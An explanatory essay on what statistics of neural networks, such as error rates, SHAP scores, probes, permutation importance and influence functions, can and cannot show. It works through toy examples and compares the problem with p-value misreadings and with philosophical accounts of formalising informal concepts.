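# Which questions the statistics of a neural network can answer, and when a statistic captures an intuitive concept

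## What a statistic of a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as an image, a patient record or a stretch of text, and returns an output, such as a label, a risk score or a guess at the next word. Large networks contain billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them what the network will do or why. Researchers therefore summarise the network with statistics. They count how often it errs, score the parts of an input by their effect on the output, or test whether some fact about the input can be recovered from the numbers the network computes internally. These statistics are tiny compared with the network, and the hard part is knowing what conclusions each one supports. This problem belongs to interpretability, also known as explainable machine learning. A similar problem exists in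 ordinary statistics, where scientists have misread significance tests for decades.

### A network, its activations and its inputs

A neural network f has adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training and fixed afterwards. The network combines an input with the weights in a series of steps, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step into an output. It adds that developers design the training process but almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

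A toy network small enough to check by hand has two inputs and one internal unit:

h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

f(x₁, x₂) = 3h

The weights are 2, −1 and 3. For the input (2, 1) the activation h is 3 and the output is 9. For the input (0, 1) both are 0.

The definition also needs an input distribution, which specifies how often each input occurs. A network that is accurate on X-rays from one hospital may be inaccurate on those from another with different machines, so most claims about a network are about the network together with some population of inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explicitly studies this pair, with the distribution representing the behaviour of interest, such as arithmetic prompts or factual questions on one topic. For the toy network, let x₁ be 0 or 2 and x₂ be 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. The outputs are then 0, 0, 9 and 3, and their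 average is 3.

### Three definitions

The vocabulary comes from *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024), a position paper written at the University of Tübingen. Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg posted the first version in February 2024. Eric Raidl joined them for the revision, which has a new title and a fuller philosophical argument and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. The revised paper starts from two kinds of object that statisticians have always summarised and adds a third. Below, ℝᵈ means all lists of d numbers, P(ℝᵈ) all probability distributions over such lists, and ℱ(ℝᵈ) all functions that turn such a list into one number.

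- A statistic of a probability distribution is a rule F : P(ℝᵈ) → ℝᵏ. A whole distribution goes in and k numbers come out. The mean, the median and the largest possible value are examples.
- A statistic of a dataset is a rule F : ℝᵈˣᵐ → ℝᵏ. Here the input is m data points of d numbers each. A sample average is one example and a p-value is another.
- A statistic of a function is a rule F : ℱ(ℝᵈ) × P(ℝᵈ) × ℝᵈ → ℝᵏ. It takes a function, a distribution of inputs and one particular input, and returns a number or a short vector.

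The last of these covers neural networks. If a network has many outputs, one picks a single number to study, such as its score for "cat". A statistic may leave some of the slots unused. For example, an error rate concerns no particular input, and a gradient needs no distribution. The definition is deliberately loose. In the earlier version, *Statistics without Interpretation* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2024) defines the distribution over ℝᵈ⁺¹ instead of ℝᵈ, which leaves room for a correct label beside each input, and remarks that the precise mathematics does not matter much at a conceptual level. The paper also defines statistics of learning algorithms, which describe a training procedure rather than any one network it produces.

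### From an error rate to a learned feature

Suppose the toy network answers "yes" whenever its output is above 0, and the right answer is "yes" only for (2, 1). Five statistics then have the following values. Those that need a particular input use (2, 1).

| Statistic | What goes in | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | function, distribution with correct labels | 25% |
| Gradient | function, one input | (6, −3) |
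| Nearest input with a different label | function, one input | (0.5, 1) |
| SHAP attribution scores | function, distribution, one input | 3.75 for x₁, 2.25 for x₂ |
| Accuracy of the best probe for x₂ | weights, distribution | 75% |

The error rate is the share of inputs that get the wrong answer, and here only (2, 3) does. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input number rises slightly. The nearest input with a different label is the one reached by the smallest total change to the two numbers that turns "yes" into "no", which here means lowering x₁ from 2 to 0.5. That point never occurs under the chosen distribution, and the definition doesn't require it to.

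Attribution scores are meant to measure how much each input feature contributed to an output. SHAP, a widely used method, computes them from averages. With nothing known about the input, the expected output is 3. Learning that x₂ is 1 raises it to 4.5, a gain of 1.5. If x₁ is already known to be 2, the expected output is 6, and learning that x₂ is 1 raises it to 9, a gain of 3. The score for x₂ is the average of the two gains, 2.25.

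The gradient for x₂ is −3, but its SHAP score is positive. Both are correct, because raising x₂ a little lowers the output, while x₂ being 1 instead of 3 has lifted this output above the average. Someone who wanted to know whether x₂ counted for or against the result would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two numbers. The SHAP score also depends on the distribution of inputs. If x₂ were always 1, its score would fall to 0, although the function would be the same and changing x₂ would still change its output. Bordt and colleagues list treating a zero score as proof of irrelevance among the common invalid interpretations of such methods.

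A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a label from a network's activations, and its accuracy is another statistic. In the toy network, h is positive exactly when x₁ is 2, so a probe can recover x₁ without error. The best possible probe for x₂ is right three times in four, because h is 0 for both (0, 1) and (0, 3). A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions in the space of activations and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. Each direction is a learned feature, and its strength on a given input is also a statistic.

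The definition needs a small change to cover statistics of activations, because networks that compute the same function can have different activations. If we rewrite the toy network as h = max(0, 6x₁ − 3x₂) and f = h, its outputs and gradient stay the same, but the activation at (2, 1) changes from 3 to 9. For statistics that depend on how the network computes its function, Bordt and colleagues therefore replace the space of functions with the space of weights.

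### Form and interpretation

Everything so far is arithmetic, and Bordt and von Luxburg observe that much of the literature stays within it. This work studies how much a statistic changes when the input changes slightly, how it behaves on simple functions such as linear ones, or which functions share the same value. These are sound questions with provable answers, but a researcher can answer all of them without knowing what the statistic's value means for a doctor or an engineer.

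Bordt and colleagues call the other half the interpretation. People ask everyday questions about a network, such as whether to trust a prediction, which features were important to it, and whether the model is relying on a spurious artefact in the image. These questions express intuitive concepts, which are informal notions that exist before any formula does. Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. They added this definition in the revision. In the first version, Bordt and von Luxburg called "interpretation" a fluffy term and tied it only to the questions people ask.

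Some statistics clearly answer a question that people would ask. A low error rate means that the network will probably label a new case from the same distribution correctly. The nearest input with a different label formalises "what would need to change to get a different prediction?", and a rejected loan applicant could act on the answer. Bordt and von Luxburg use the gradient as their example of a statistic with a simple definition and an unclear use. For a network that classifies images, they argue, the formula alone does not show whether the gradient can answer any question a person would ask. The gradient does measure sensitivity, meaning how fast the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. But people who look at gradient maps of an image usually want to know which parts of the picture the network relied on, and the formula does not answer that question.

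No proof can fully establish that a statistic captures an intuitive concept, because the concept is informal. Arguments can still make the match more or less convincing, and philosophers have studied several kinds of argument for doing this.

### Why "explanation" is a further claim

Papers tend to call the output of SHAP and similar methods an explanation. Bordt and von Luxburg describe an explanation as a statistic of a function plus the claim that the statistic is useful for interpretation. Computing the statistic does not establish this claim, which they write "demands verification".

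Bordt and von Luxburg propose to assume that a statistic has no interpretation until somebody states what it means or which questions it answers. They put the burden of proof on whoever claims an interpretation because any rule that turns a function into a few numbers is a statistic. There are infinitely many such rules, and most of them correspond to nothing a human would want to know. For example, the toy network's output at (2, 1) multiplied by its output at (2, 3), minus its error rate, is a valid statistic. Bordt and von Luxburg concede that they know of no valid method for showing that a statistic lacks an interpretation.

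Experiments give reason for that caution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and got "significant" brain responses from the standard analysis. The 2025 paper reports a similar experiment on BERT, a well-known type of language network, with random weights in place of trained ones. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from IMDb through it and compared the activations with a label for whether each sentence was positive or negative. Many correlations were nominally significant, and a simple probe predicted the label with nontrivial accuracy, even though the network had never learned anything about sentiment or language.

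The paper describes the correlations as an easy case because a standard correction for multiple testing removes them. The probe instead raises the worry that the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about, which the paper lists as one of four types of failure. The probe's accuracy is real, but it does not by itself show that the network computes sentiment.

The word "explanation" may encourage such additions. Bordt and colleagues suspect that it invites comparison with the reasons a person gives for a decision, a resemblance they consider superficial. They think much of the field has been shaped by the opposing view, that a good algorithmic explanation would let us understand a model much as we understand a colleague who tells us why they did something. Calling a vector of attribution scores an explanation does not give us that kind of understanding, though some future method might.

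### What a p-value of 0.03 means

It is well documented that people read too much into p-values, which are much simpler than anything computed from a neural network. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo and yields p = 0.03. This p-value is a statistic of a dataset because it is a single number computed from all the trial's measurements.

The American Statistical Association informally defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). The model normally includes a null hypothesis, here that the drug has no effect. If the drug did nothing and every other assumption of the test held, a difference at least this large would occur in 3 of every 100 such trials. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals,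 and power*, emphasize that the p-value depends on those other assumptions too. It can also be small because someone broke the study protocol, or ran several analyses and reported the one with the smallest p.

A p-value of 0.03 is commonly misread as a 3% chance that the drug does nothing. This misreading comes first in Greenland and colleagues' list of 25 misinterpretations. The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so its result cannot be the probability of that hypothesis. To get that probability, one also needs to know how often drugs of this kind work.

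*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) shows the effect with imaginary tests of 1,000 drugs. Suppose 100 of the drugs work and 900 are inert, and researchers announce a discovery whenever p is 0.05 or less. By chance, 45 of the inert drugs (5%) pass. If the trials are large enough to detect 80% of the working drugs, another 80 pass. Of the 125 announced discoveries, 45 (36%) are false, although every test used a threshold of 5%.

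A p-value of exactly 0.03 needs a different calculation. *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) uses fairly mild assumptions about the size of real effects to derive a lower bound, −e · p · ln p, on the factor by which the data multiply the odds in favour of the null hypothesis. For p = 0.03 the factor is about 0.29. If half of all candidate drugs are inert (odds of 1 to 1), the chance that this one is inert is still at least 22%. If nine in ten are inert (odds of 9 to 1), the chance is at least 72%. The bound drops to about 3%, the figure people get by misreading the p-value as the chance that the drug is inert, only if nine in ten candidates work.

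Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, called Colquhoun's assumption that a tenth of the tested effects are real "wholly unrealistic", but admitted that they did not know the true share either. Changing the assumed share changes the estimated risk that a positive result is wrong, but not the p-value, which is calculated without it. Two laboratories can therefore both report a p-value of 0.03 and face very different risks of being wrong, if the share of tested drugs that work differs between them.

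Sellke and colleagues judged that teaching the formal definition of the p-value while warning against its misuse had been "an abysmal failure". Bordt and colleagues argue that this lesson applies even more strongly to neural networks, because the p-value at least has a correct interpretation, while many attribution methods have none.

### Two questions for any statistic

Bordt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to probes and sparse autoencoders. They note that an attribution method is a single statistic proposed for all functions, whereas researchers who study a network's activations usually search for a statistic that gives insight into one fixed network. Once researchers have chosen a statistic, they still have to ask whether it relates to any intuitive concept and what concrete questions it can answer.

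The p-value formalises how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, and it answers the question of how often a difference at least this large would then occur. The nearest input with a different label also answers a clear question, but only about one input. The point (0.5, 1) shows what would change the result for the input (2, 1), but not for other inputs. SHAP's value of 2.25 for x₂ is the average of two gains in expected output, but it is still open whether people mean that average when they ask how important x₂ was. Other attribution methods give very different scores for the same prediction, and Bordt and colleagues point out that these methods cannot all be formalising the same concept.

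## Statistics of one trained network and statistics of a method

The toy network's error rate, gradient and SHAP scores all describe one function, with the weights 2, −1 and 3. Training normally starts from random weights and visits the examples in random order, so a second run might well end with different weights. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Different seeds can produce functions with different gradients and attribution scores, so it matters whether a claim about "the model" is about one trained network or about the networks its training method tends to produce.

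### Statistics of a learning algorithm

For the training method, the 2024 preprint by Bordt and von Luxburg has a separate definition. A statistic of a learning algorithm is a rule

F : 𝒜(⋃ₘ ℝᵐˣᵈ) → ℝᵏ

Here ⋃ₘ ℝᵐˣᵈ is the set of datasets of any size m, and 𝒜(⋃ₘ ℝᵐˣᵈ) is the set of learning algorithms that turn such a dataset into a function in ℱ(ℝᵈ). The statistic takes the whole training procedure as input and returns k numbers.

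One example is algorithmic stability, which measures how much the learned function's predictions change when a few training examples change. Suppose an algorithm always predicts the average of its 100 training labels, all between 0 and 1. Replacing one label changes its predictions by at most 0.01. If an algorithm instead always predicts the first label in the dataset, replacing that label can change its predictions by as much as 1. Both algorithms might return the same function, a constant 0.5, so you can't tell from the function alone how stable the algorithm is. The other example is data attribution, which measures how much each training example contributed to what the trained network does.

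The definition doesn't include the random seed, although one dataset can yield many different networks. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore treat each training run as one draw from a probability distribution over trained networks. Averaging any statistic of a function over these draws gives a corresponding statistic of the method. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) writes this average as E_F[Ψ], where Ψ is the statistic and F is the distribution of trained models. The average is a legitimate summary of the method, but it may not be close to the statistic's value for any network the method produces.

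### Two runs that learn different features

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, such as the readings of two thermometers in the same room, are identical in every training example. Each has variance 1, and the correct output is y = x₁. One training run produces the network f = x₁ and another produces f = x₂. Both networks are correct on every training example, and their outputs are identical on any test input where x₁ = x₂.

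Permutation importance measures how much a network uses a feature by shuffling that feature's values among the inputs and recording the rise in error. Shuffling x₁ gives the first network a reading x₁′ from another example. Its average squared error rises from 0 to E(x₁′ − x₁)² = 1 + 1 = 2, because the variances of two independent readings add. The second network ignores x₁, so its error stays at 0. If training is equally likely to produce either network, x₁ and x₂ each have an average importance of 1 over training runs.

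A network that computed (x₁ + x₂)/2 would fit the training data just as well. Shuffling x₁ would move its output half as far, which would raise the squared error a quarter as much, by 0.5. These values agree with a formula for linear models that *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) uses as a check, in which a feature's importance is about twice its squared coefficient times its variance.

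| | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First run, f = x₁ | 2 | 0 |
| Second run, f = x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| Average over the two runs | 1 | 1 |
| The network (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average of 1 describes none of the three networks. A network that used both thermometers about equally, as the average suggests, would score 0.5. If the second thermometer breaks after deployment, the first network works as before, the second outputs nonsense, and the third is off by half of the thermometer's error.

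Averaging the outputs of the two runs also gives the network (x₁ + x₂)/2. Explaining the averaged network gives 0.5, while averaging the two explanations gives 1, so the order changes the answer. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) favours combining the models first. For permutation importance, its theory also requires the shuffled inputs to stay within the range of combinations in the data. The thermometer example breaks this condition, because the two readings are always equal in the training data.

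*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that permutation can be highly misleading when features depend on one another, because shuffling tests the network on inputs unlike any it has seen. A common remedy is to draw the new value of x₁ only from values that occur together with the given x₂. In this example, that always returns the old value, so both features get an importance of 0 in all three networks. This restricted version is useful for finding out what x₁ adds once x₂ is known. An engineer worried about a broken thermometer needs the unrestricted version, because a breakdown would produce the mismatched readings that the restriction excludes.

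### Importance for a model and importance for a learner

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, give the two quantities separate names. The permutation feature importance (PFI) of a trained model f̂ is

PFI(f̂) = E[L(y, f̂(x̃))] − E[L(y, f̂(x))]

where L is the loss, a measure of error, and x̃ is the input with one feature resampled. They call this the model-PFI. The learner-PFI is E_F[PFI(f̂)], its average over the models that the training procedure produces. To estimate it, they refit the model about 15 times on different samples of the data and average the results. The refits therefore vary mainly because their training data vary, whereas a comparison of seeds keeps the data the same.

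The model-PFI is uncertain only because the test set is finite and the resampling is random. This uncertainty vanishes with enough test inputs, but refitting the model may still give a very different value. A narrow confidence interval around the model-PFI is therefore no evidence about other models trained with the same procedure.

Intervals for the learner-PFI can be too narrow because, in practice, the refits share much of their training data and so resemble one another more than independent models would. In Molnar and colleagues' simulations with a single dataset, intervals that should have contained the true average 95% of the time contained it only 21% to 68% of the time. A standard correction for the shared data raised this to between 59% and 99%, depending on the model and the setting.

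Another example in the same paper uses 918 records on heart disease. The slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram and the type of chest pain mattered most both in a single random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and in an average over 15 refitted forests. Among the lower-ranked features, cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram ranked higher in the single forest, while sex and a measurement taken during exercise ranked higher in the refits. In both analyses, the intervals for all but the top two features included zero. A researcher with only the single forest could easily have reported cholesterol as a finding.

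Software has begun to make users choose between studying one trained model and studying the method that trains it. In *xplainfi* (2026), an R package, the user passes either a trained model or an untrained learner with a plan for resampling the data. The corrected intervals are available only for the learner, because they require refitting the model several times.

### The range over all good models

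A third approach is to consider every model that predicts well, however it was trained. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call these models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. The set contains every model in a chosen class whose expected loss exceeds that of a reference model by at most ε.

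Model reliance measures how much a single model relies on a feature. It is the loss with the feature shuffled divided by the loss without shuffling, so a value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss, and 1 means no reliance. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set. If even the highest value is low, no good model in the class needs the feature much, and if even the lowest is high, every good model depends on it.

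The thermometer networks have zero loss, so importance has to be computed by subtracting losses instead of dividing them, a variant that Fisher and colleagues also allow. Let the class contain all weighted averages a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ with a between 0 and 1. Every one of them fits perfectly, and the importance of x₁ is 2a², which ranges from 0 to 2. This range is more informative than the average of 1 because it shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine how much the network relies on x₁. However, the range depends on the class. If negative weights are allowed, 10x₁ − 9x₂ also fits perfectly, and the importance of x₁ is then 200.

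Fisher and colleagues distinguish all this from what they call algorithm reliance, which is measured by training once with the feature and once without it, then comparing the losses. For the thermometers the difference is 0, because a network trained without x₁ can use x₂. The training procedure therefore doesn't need x₁, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude the same about the first network, which uses only x₁.

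Fisher and colleagues developed the range partly for models that outsiders cannot inspect. One such model is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They fitted a broad class of models to COMPAS scores from Broward County and calculated how much any accurate imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one accurate imitation in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. With access to COMPAS, they could have measured its reliance directly and would not have needed the assumption.

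The approach also has practical limits. Fisher and colleagues left open how to do the calculation for neural networks, and *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that existing importance measures for Rashomon sets were unstable when the data changed slightly.

### What influence functions estimate

Among the questions that people reasonably ask about a model, Bordt and von Luxburg list whether some output is due to the Harry Potter novels having been in its training data. The direct way to find out is to train again without the novels and compare. For a single training example this is called leave-one-out retraining, and repeating it for every example is far too expensive. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

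θ₋z ≈ θ* + (1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here θ* are the trained weights, θ₋z are the weights when trained without example z, and N is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. The matrix H describes how steeply the total training loss curves around θ*. Removing z moves the weights less in steeply curved directions, because moving that way would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions.

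Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tested what the formula approximates in practice. They deleted randomly chosen training examples one at a time and compared the formula's predicted changes in test loss with the changes calculated in three other ways. For five networks that classify handwritten digits, the correlation with retraining from the original starting weights ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. The correlation ranged from −0.28 to 0.51 when they instead continued training from the finished weights without the example, and from 0.81 to 0.99 when they used a quantity they call the proximal Bregman response function.

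This function gives the weights θ that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ are the weights of the network as it stands, whether or not training has finished. The first term penalises any change in the network's predictions on its training data, with D measuring the mismatch. The second rewards a higher loss on z, and ε sets its weight. The last keeps the weights close to where they were. In words, it describes how this network would change if someone made it fit z a little worse and disturbed everything else as little as possible.

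Bae and colleagues split the gap between influence functions and retraining into five parts. Three come from differences in the question, because influence functions start from the finished weights, stay close to them, and work with a network that has not fully converged. The other two are approximation errors, which were at least ten times smaller for most networks they tested. They conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the one people usually have in mind.

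Bordt and von Luxburg count data attribution among the statistics of a learning algorithm, which is right for leave-one-out retraining. In practice, however, influence functions track something closer to a statistic of one trained network together with its training data. This statistic can still help find mislabelled examples, as Bae and colleagues show, but it doesn't establish what a network trained without the Harry Potter novels would have written.

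Later work has adopted the new target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used it for large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents it as a remedy for the original formula's poor results. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that researchers should state the target separately from the approximation they use to estimate it.

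Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead attribute the low correlations to variation between training runs. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained networks, while two runs on identical data can differ a great deal. Differences between individual runs are therefore mostly noise, and even good influence estimates should match them poorly. They prove that, under certain conditions, adding the influence estimate to the weights of many trained networks gives roughly the networks that training without the example would have produced. On this view, influence functions describe the training method when applied across many runs. The proof applies only if training settles into a minimum of the loss, and the experiments use small networks, so the result may not carry over to large language models that stop training early.

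Their framework also shows that measures based on the average prediction can overlook an example that matters. In a small regression task, removing one example shifted the average more than removing any other. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run.

A method can also remove the randomness. *MAGIC* (2025) keeps every random choice fixed and differentiates through the entire training run to predict how one specific network would have turned out on different data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes its predictions as near-perfect. For one test image, the calculation takes about three to five times as much computation as training the network. It would have to be repeated for a new seed, and the scores could change. *f-INE* (2025) found that several popular attribution methods gave inconsistent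 scores when only the order of the training data changed.

### How much training runs differ

How well one training run represents its method depends on what one measures. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs of language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The course of training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities of such models. Runs with different seeds first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. The smaller models never completed the second convergence, and predictions of rare words agreed less than those of common ones.

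*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models with three seeds and tested their grammar under 3,264 combinations of construction and training set-up. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the combinations the gap was 0.16 or more. A researcher who tested one construction with one seed could therefore get an unrepresentative score.

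*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek in three runs that differed only in the seed. All three resulting models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, but the share of answers that lacked the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy also varied, with an estimated standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points between runs. With that much variation, the paper calculates that it would need about 11 seeds per training recipe to confirm its largest effect, a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm a difference of 3.2 points. These seed counts are rough, because three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

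Nobody could have known from a single run which of these measurements would be stable. Methods for studying a network's internals can add variation of their own. For example, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a task) may give different results when repeated.

### Choosing a statistic by searching for it

Statistics also differ in where their formulas come from. SHAP's formula is already defined for every network, whereas researchers who study one network's internals often try many neurons, directions and probes until they find one that tracks something interesting.

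Picking the best of many directions in a network's activations can make its accuracy look higher than it is. Suppose 100 sentences are labeled by coin flips, and each of 1,000 unrelated directions is used to guess the labels. A typical direction gets about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5, but the best will get about 66 right by luck. If a researcher reports only that direction, it appears to predict the label with 66% accuracy. Its expected accuracy on new sentences labeled the same way is 50%.

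The same thing happens when one searches over models. Fisher and colleagues note that the model with the highest measured reliance on a feature may be the one whose measurement contains the most error. They prove a bound on the error that holds for all models in a class at once, including the one the search selects. The bound is looser for more complex classes and tighter for larger samples, so a wider search needs more data for an equally tight bound.

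Someone who tests a fixed list of 1,000 candidates can also correct for their number, as in the dead salmon study. But in much interpretability research, a researcher looks at some results, has an idea, tries another layer or set of prompts, and soon cannot say how many candidates there were. The safest check is then to set some data aside at the start, choose one statistic after searching the rest, and compute it once on the data set aside. Analysts need the same care if they try several attribution methods, such as SHAP, and keep the one with the most convincing picture. Bordt and colleagues cite work that compares practices in explainable machine learning with p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

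The fresh data needed to test a claim depends on whether the claim is about one network or the training method. New sentences can confirm that a direction in one network predicts the label. To show that the training method reliably produces such a direction, researchers have to train new networks and repeat the whole search in each, because a direction found in one network may not mean anything in the activations of another.

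### Audits, training methods and the outside world

An auditor of a deployed network needs statistics of that network, computed with the weights in use and on inputs like those it will receive. For the first thermometer network, the auditor needs the values 2 and 0, because their average of 1 would hide the risk. If the developer retrains the network, even with the same recipe, the auditor has to measure again. Bordt and colleagues add that an auditor who already has a metric for the property in question, such as fairness or robustness, should compute it instead of inferring the property from general-purpose explanations.

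A claim about a training method needs a statistic of the method, which requires several training runs. Ten thousand test questions can measure one network's accuracy very precisely, but that is still only one observation of the method. The result should include the spread between runs as well as the average. In the Greek experiment, the failure rate was 3% with one seed and 41% with another, so a single run could have made the method look either reliable or broken.

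Neither kind of statistic is enough for a claim about the outside world. If the true rule had been y = x₂ instead of y = x₁, the training data would be the same, and so would every network and every average over networks. Only new observations in which the two thermometers disagree could show which rule is right.

Molnar and colleagues make the link to the world explicit by defining a third importance, which is a feature's importance in the true relationship between inputs and outcome. The learner-PFI matches it if the training procedure is right on average, the loss is squared error, and the resampling preserves the dependence between features. The first condition is hard to test because the true relationship is unknown. Even a perfect match would show only which features help to predict the outcome, not which ones cause it. Chest pain was one of the two leading features in both heart-disease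 analyses, but it is a symptom, so relieving it would not cure the disease.

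## How to judge whether a statistic captures an intuitive concept

Suppose an engineer calculates that the permutation importance of x₁ in the first thermometer network is 2. The calculation is exact, but the engineer still has to show that the number measures what people mean by "important", which can't be proved because that concept is informal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* recounts that the logician Stephen Kleene made the same point in 1952 about a formal definition of computability. Kleene thought that because the definition made a vague concept exact, people could collect evidence for it but never prove it. Philosophers, mathematicians and psychologists have worked out several kinds of evidence that a formal definition matches an informal concept, though each kind can mislead.

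### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap did not require a perfect match. He proposed to replace a vague concept with an exact one that serves the purpose better, and called this explication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, the work begins with clarifying which uses of the word matter. Alfred Tarski, for example, explicated "true" as people apply it to sentences and left "true friend" alone. Carnap then looked for four qualities in the replacement:

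- Exactness: clear rules govern its use, where possible within a logical or mathematical framework.
- Similarity: it preserves many of the uses that the clarification picked out.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to state general laws, or connects the subject to theories that already work.
- Simplicity: among candidates that do equally well on the other three, the simplest is best.

Similarity and fruitfulness can conflict. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales, but biologists found the concept more fruitful after they excluded whales. Carnap accepted such losses of similarity when the new concept was more fruitful.

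Carnap's work on confirmation shows why the clarification matters. Scientists often say that evidence E "confirms" a hypothesis H, and Carnap distinguished two things they might mean. E absolutely confirms H if the probability of H given E is above some threshold, such as 90%. E incrementally confirms H if it raises the probability of H. For example, a medical test result that raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 0.1% to 5% confirms the diagnosis incrementally but not absolutely.

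People who mix the two meanings can "prove" that any statement confirms any other, a paradox that the philosopher Carl Hempel described in 1945. In a simple version, the claim "it rained today and the moon is made of cheese" predicts rain, so today's rain confirms it. Evidence that confirms a claim also confirms whatever follows from it, so the rain confirms that the moon is made of cheese. This argument first treats a successful prediction as confirmation, which is right only for incremental confirmation. It then extends the confirmation to the claim's consequences, which is right only for absolute confirmation. Carnap admitted that parts of the first edition of his own book mixed the two meanings.

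"Importance" is also a vague concept that needs an exact replacement. For the first thermometer network, shuffling x₁ raises the error by 2, while retraining without x₁ leaves it unchanged. Both measures are exact, simple and fruitful. The first is useful to an engineer who fears a broken sensor, and the second to a manager who wants to buy fewer sensors. On Carnap's view, a vague concept has no single correct replacement, so the choice between these measures depends on the purpose.

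The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept does not solve the original problem and only serves "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many philosophical problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once people speak exactly. That answer works for the cheese paradox, but less well for a court deciding whether a lender's model discriminates. The court has to answer the legal question, so someone has to argue that the exact substitute bears on it.

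### The argument by convergence

Bordt and colleagues describe two main strategies for arguing that a statistic captures an intuitive concept. One is to show that independent attempts to formalise the concept are equivalent, and their example is computability. In the 1930s, logicians wanted to define exactly what a person can calculate by following rules with pencil and paper, without any insight. Alonzo Church proposed a definition based on the lambda calculus, a notation for building functions. Kurt Gödel defined the general recursive functions, and Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. All three definitions pick out the same class of functions, and so does every later attempt.

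This agreement is more impressive because one of the definitions came from someone who had rejected the other. Chen (2026), in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*, recounts that Gödel thought Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel presented his own definition in 1934, though he was not convinced that it was complete either. Church and Kleene then proved that the two definitions pick out the same functions.

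Definitions of a concept can be equivalent and still all fail to capture it. The logician Georg Kreisel asked of the computability definitions, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" An earlier candidate, the class of primitive recursive functions introduced in 1923, might have seemed to include everything that people can calculate by rule, until Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function outside it in 1928. Every equivalent definition of the class would have left out that function too.

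For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives more weight to an argument of Turing's that doesn't depend on agreement. Turing listed the limits on a person doing a calculation: they use finitely many kinds of symbol, see a limited number of squares of paper at once, change one symbol at a time, and pass through finitely many relevant states of mind. He then showed that a machine could do the same work, so anyone who accepts the list has to accept that conclusion. Gödel later questioned the list because he thought that the mind keeps developing and that the number of its states might have no fixed limit.

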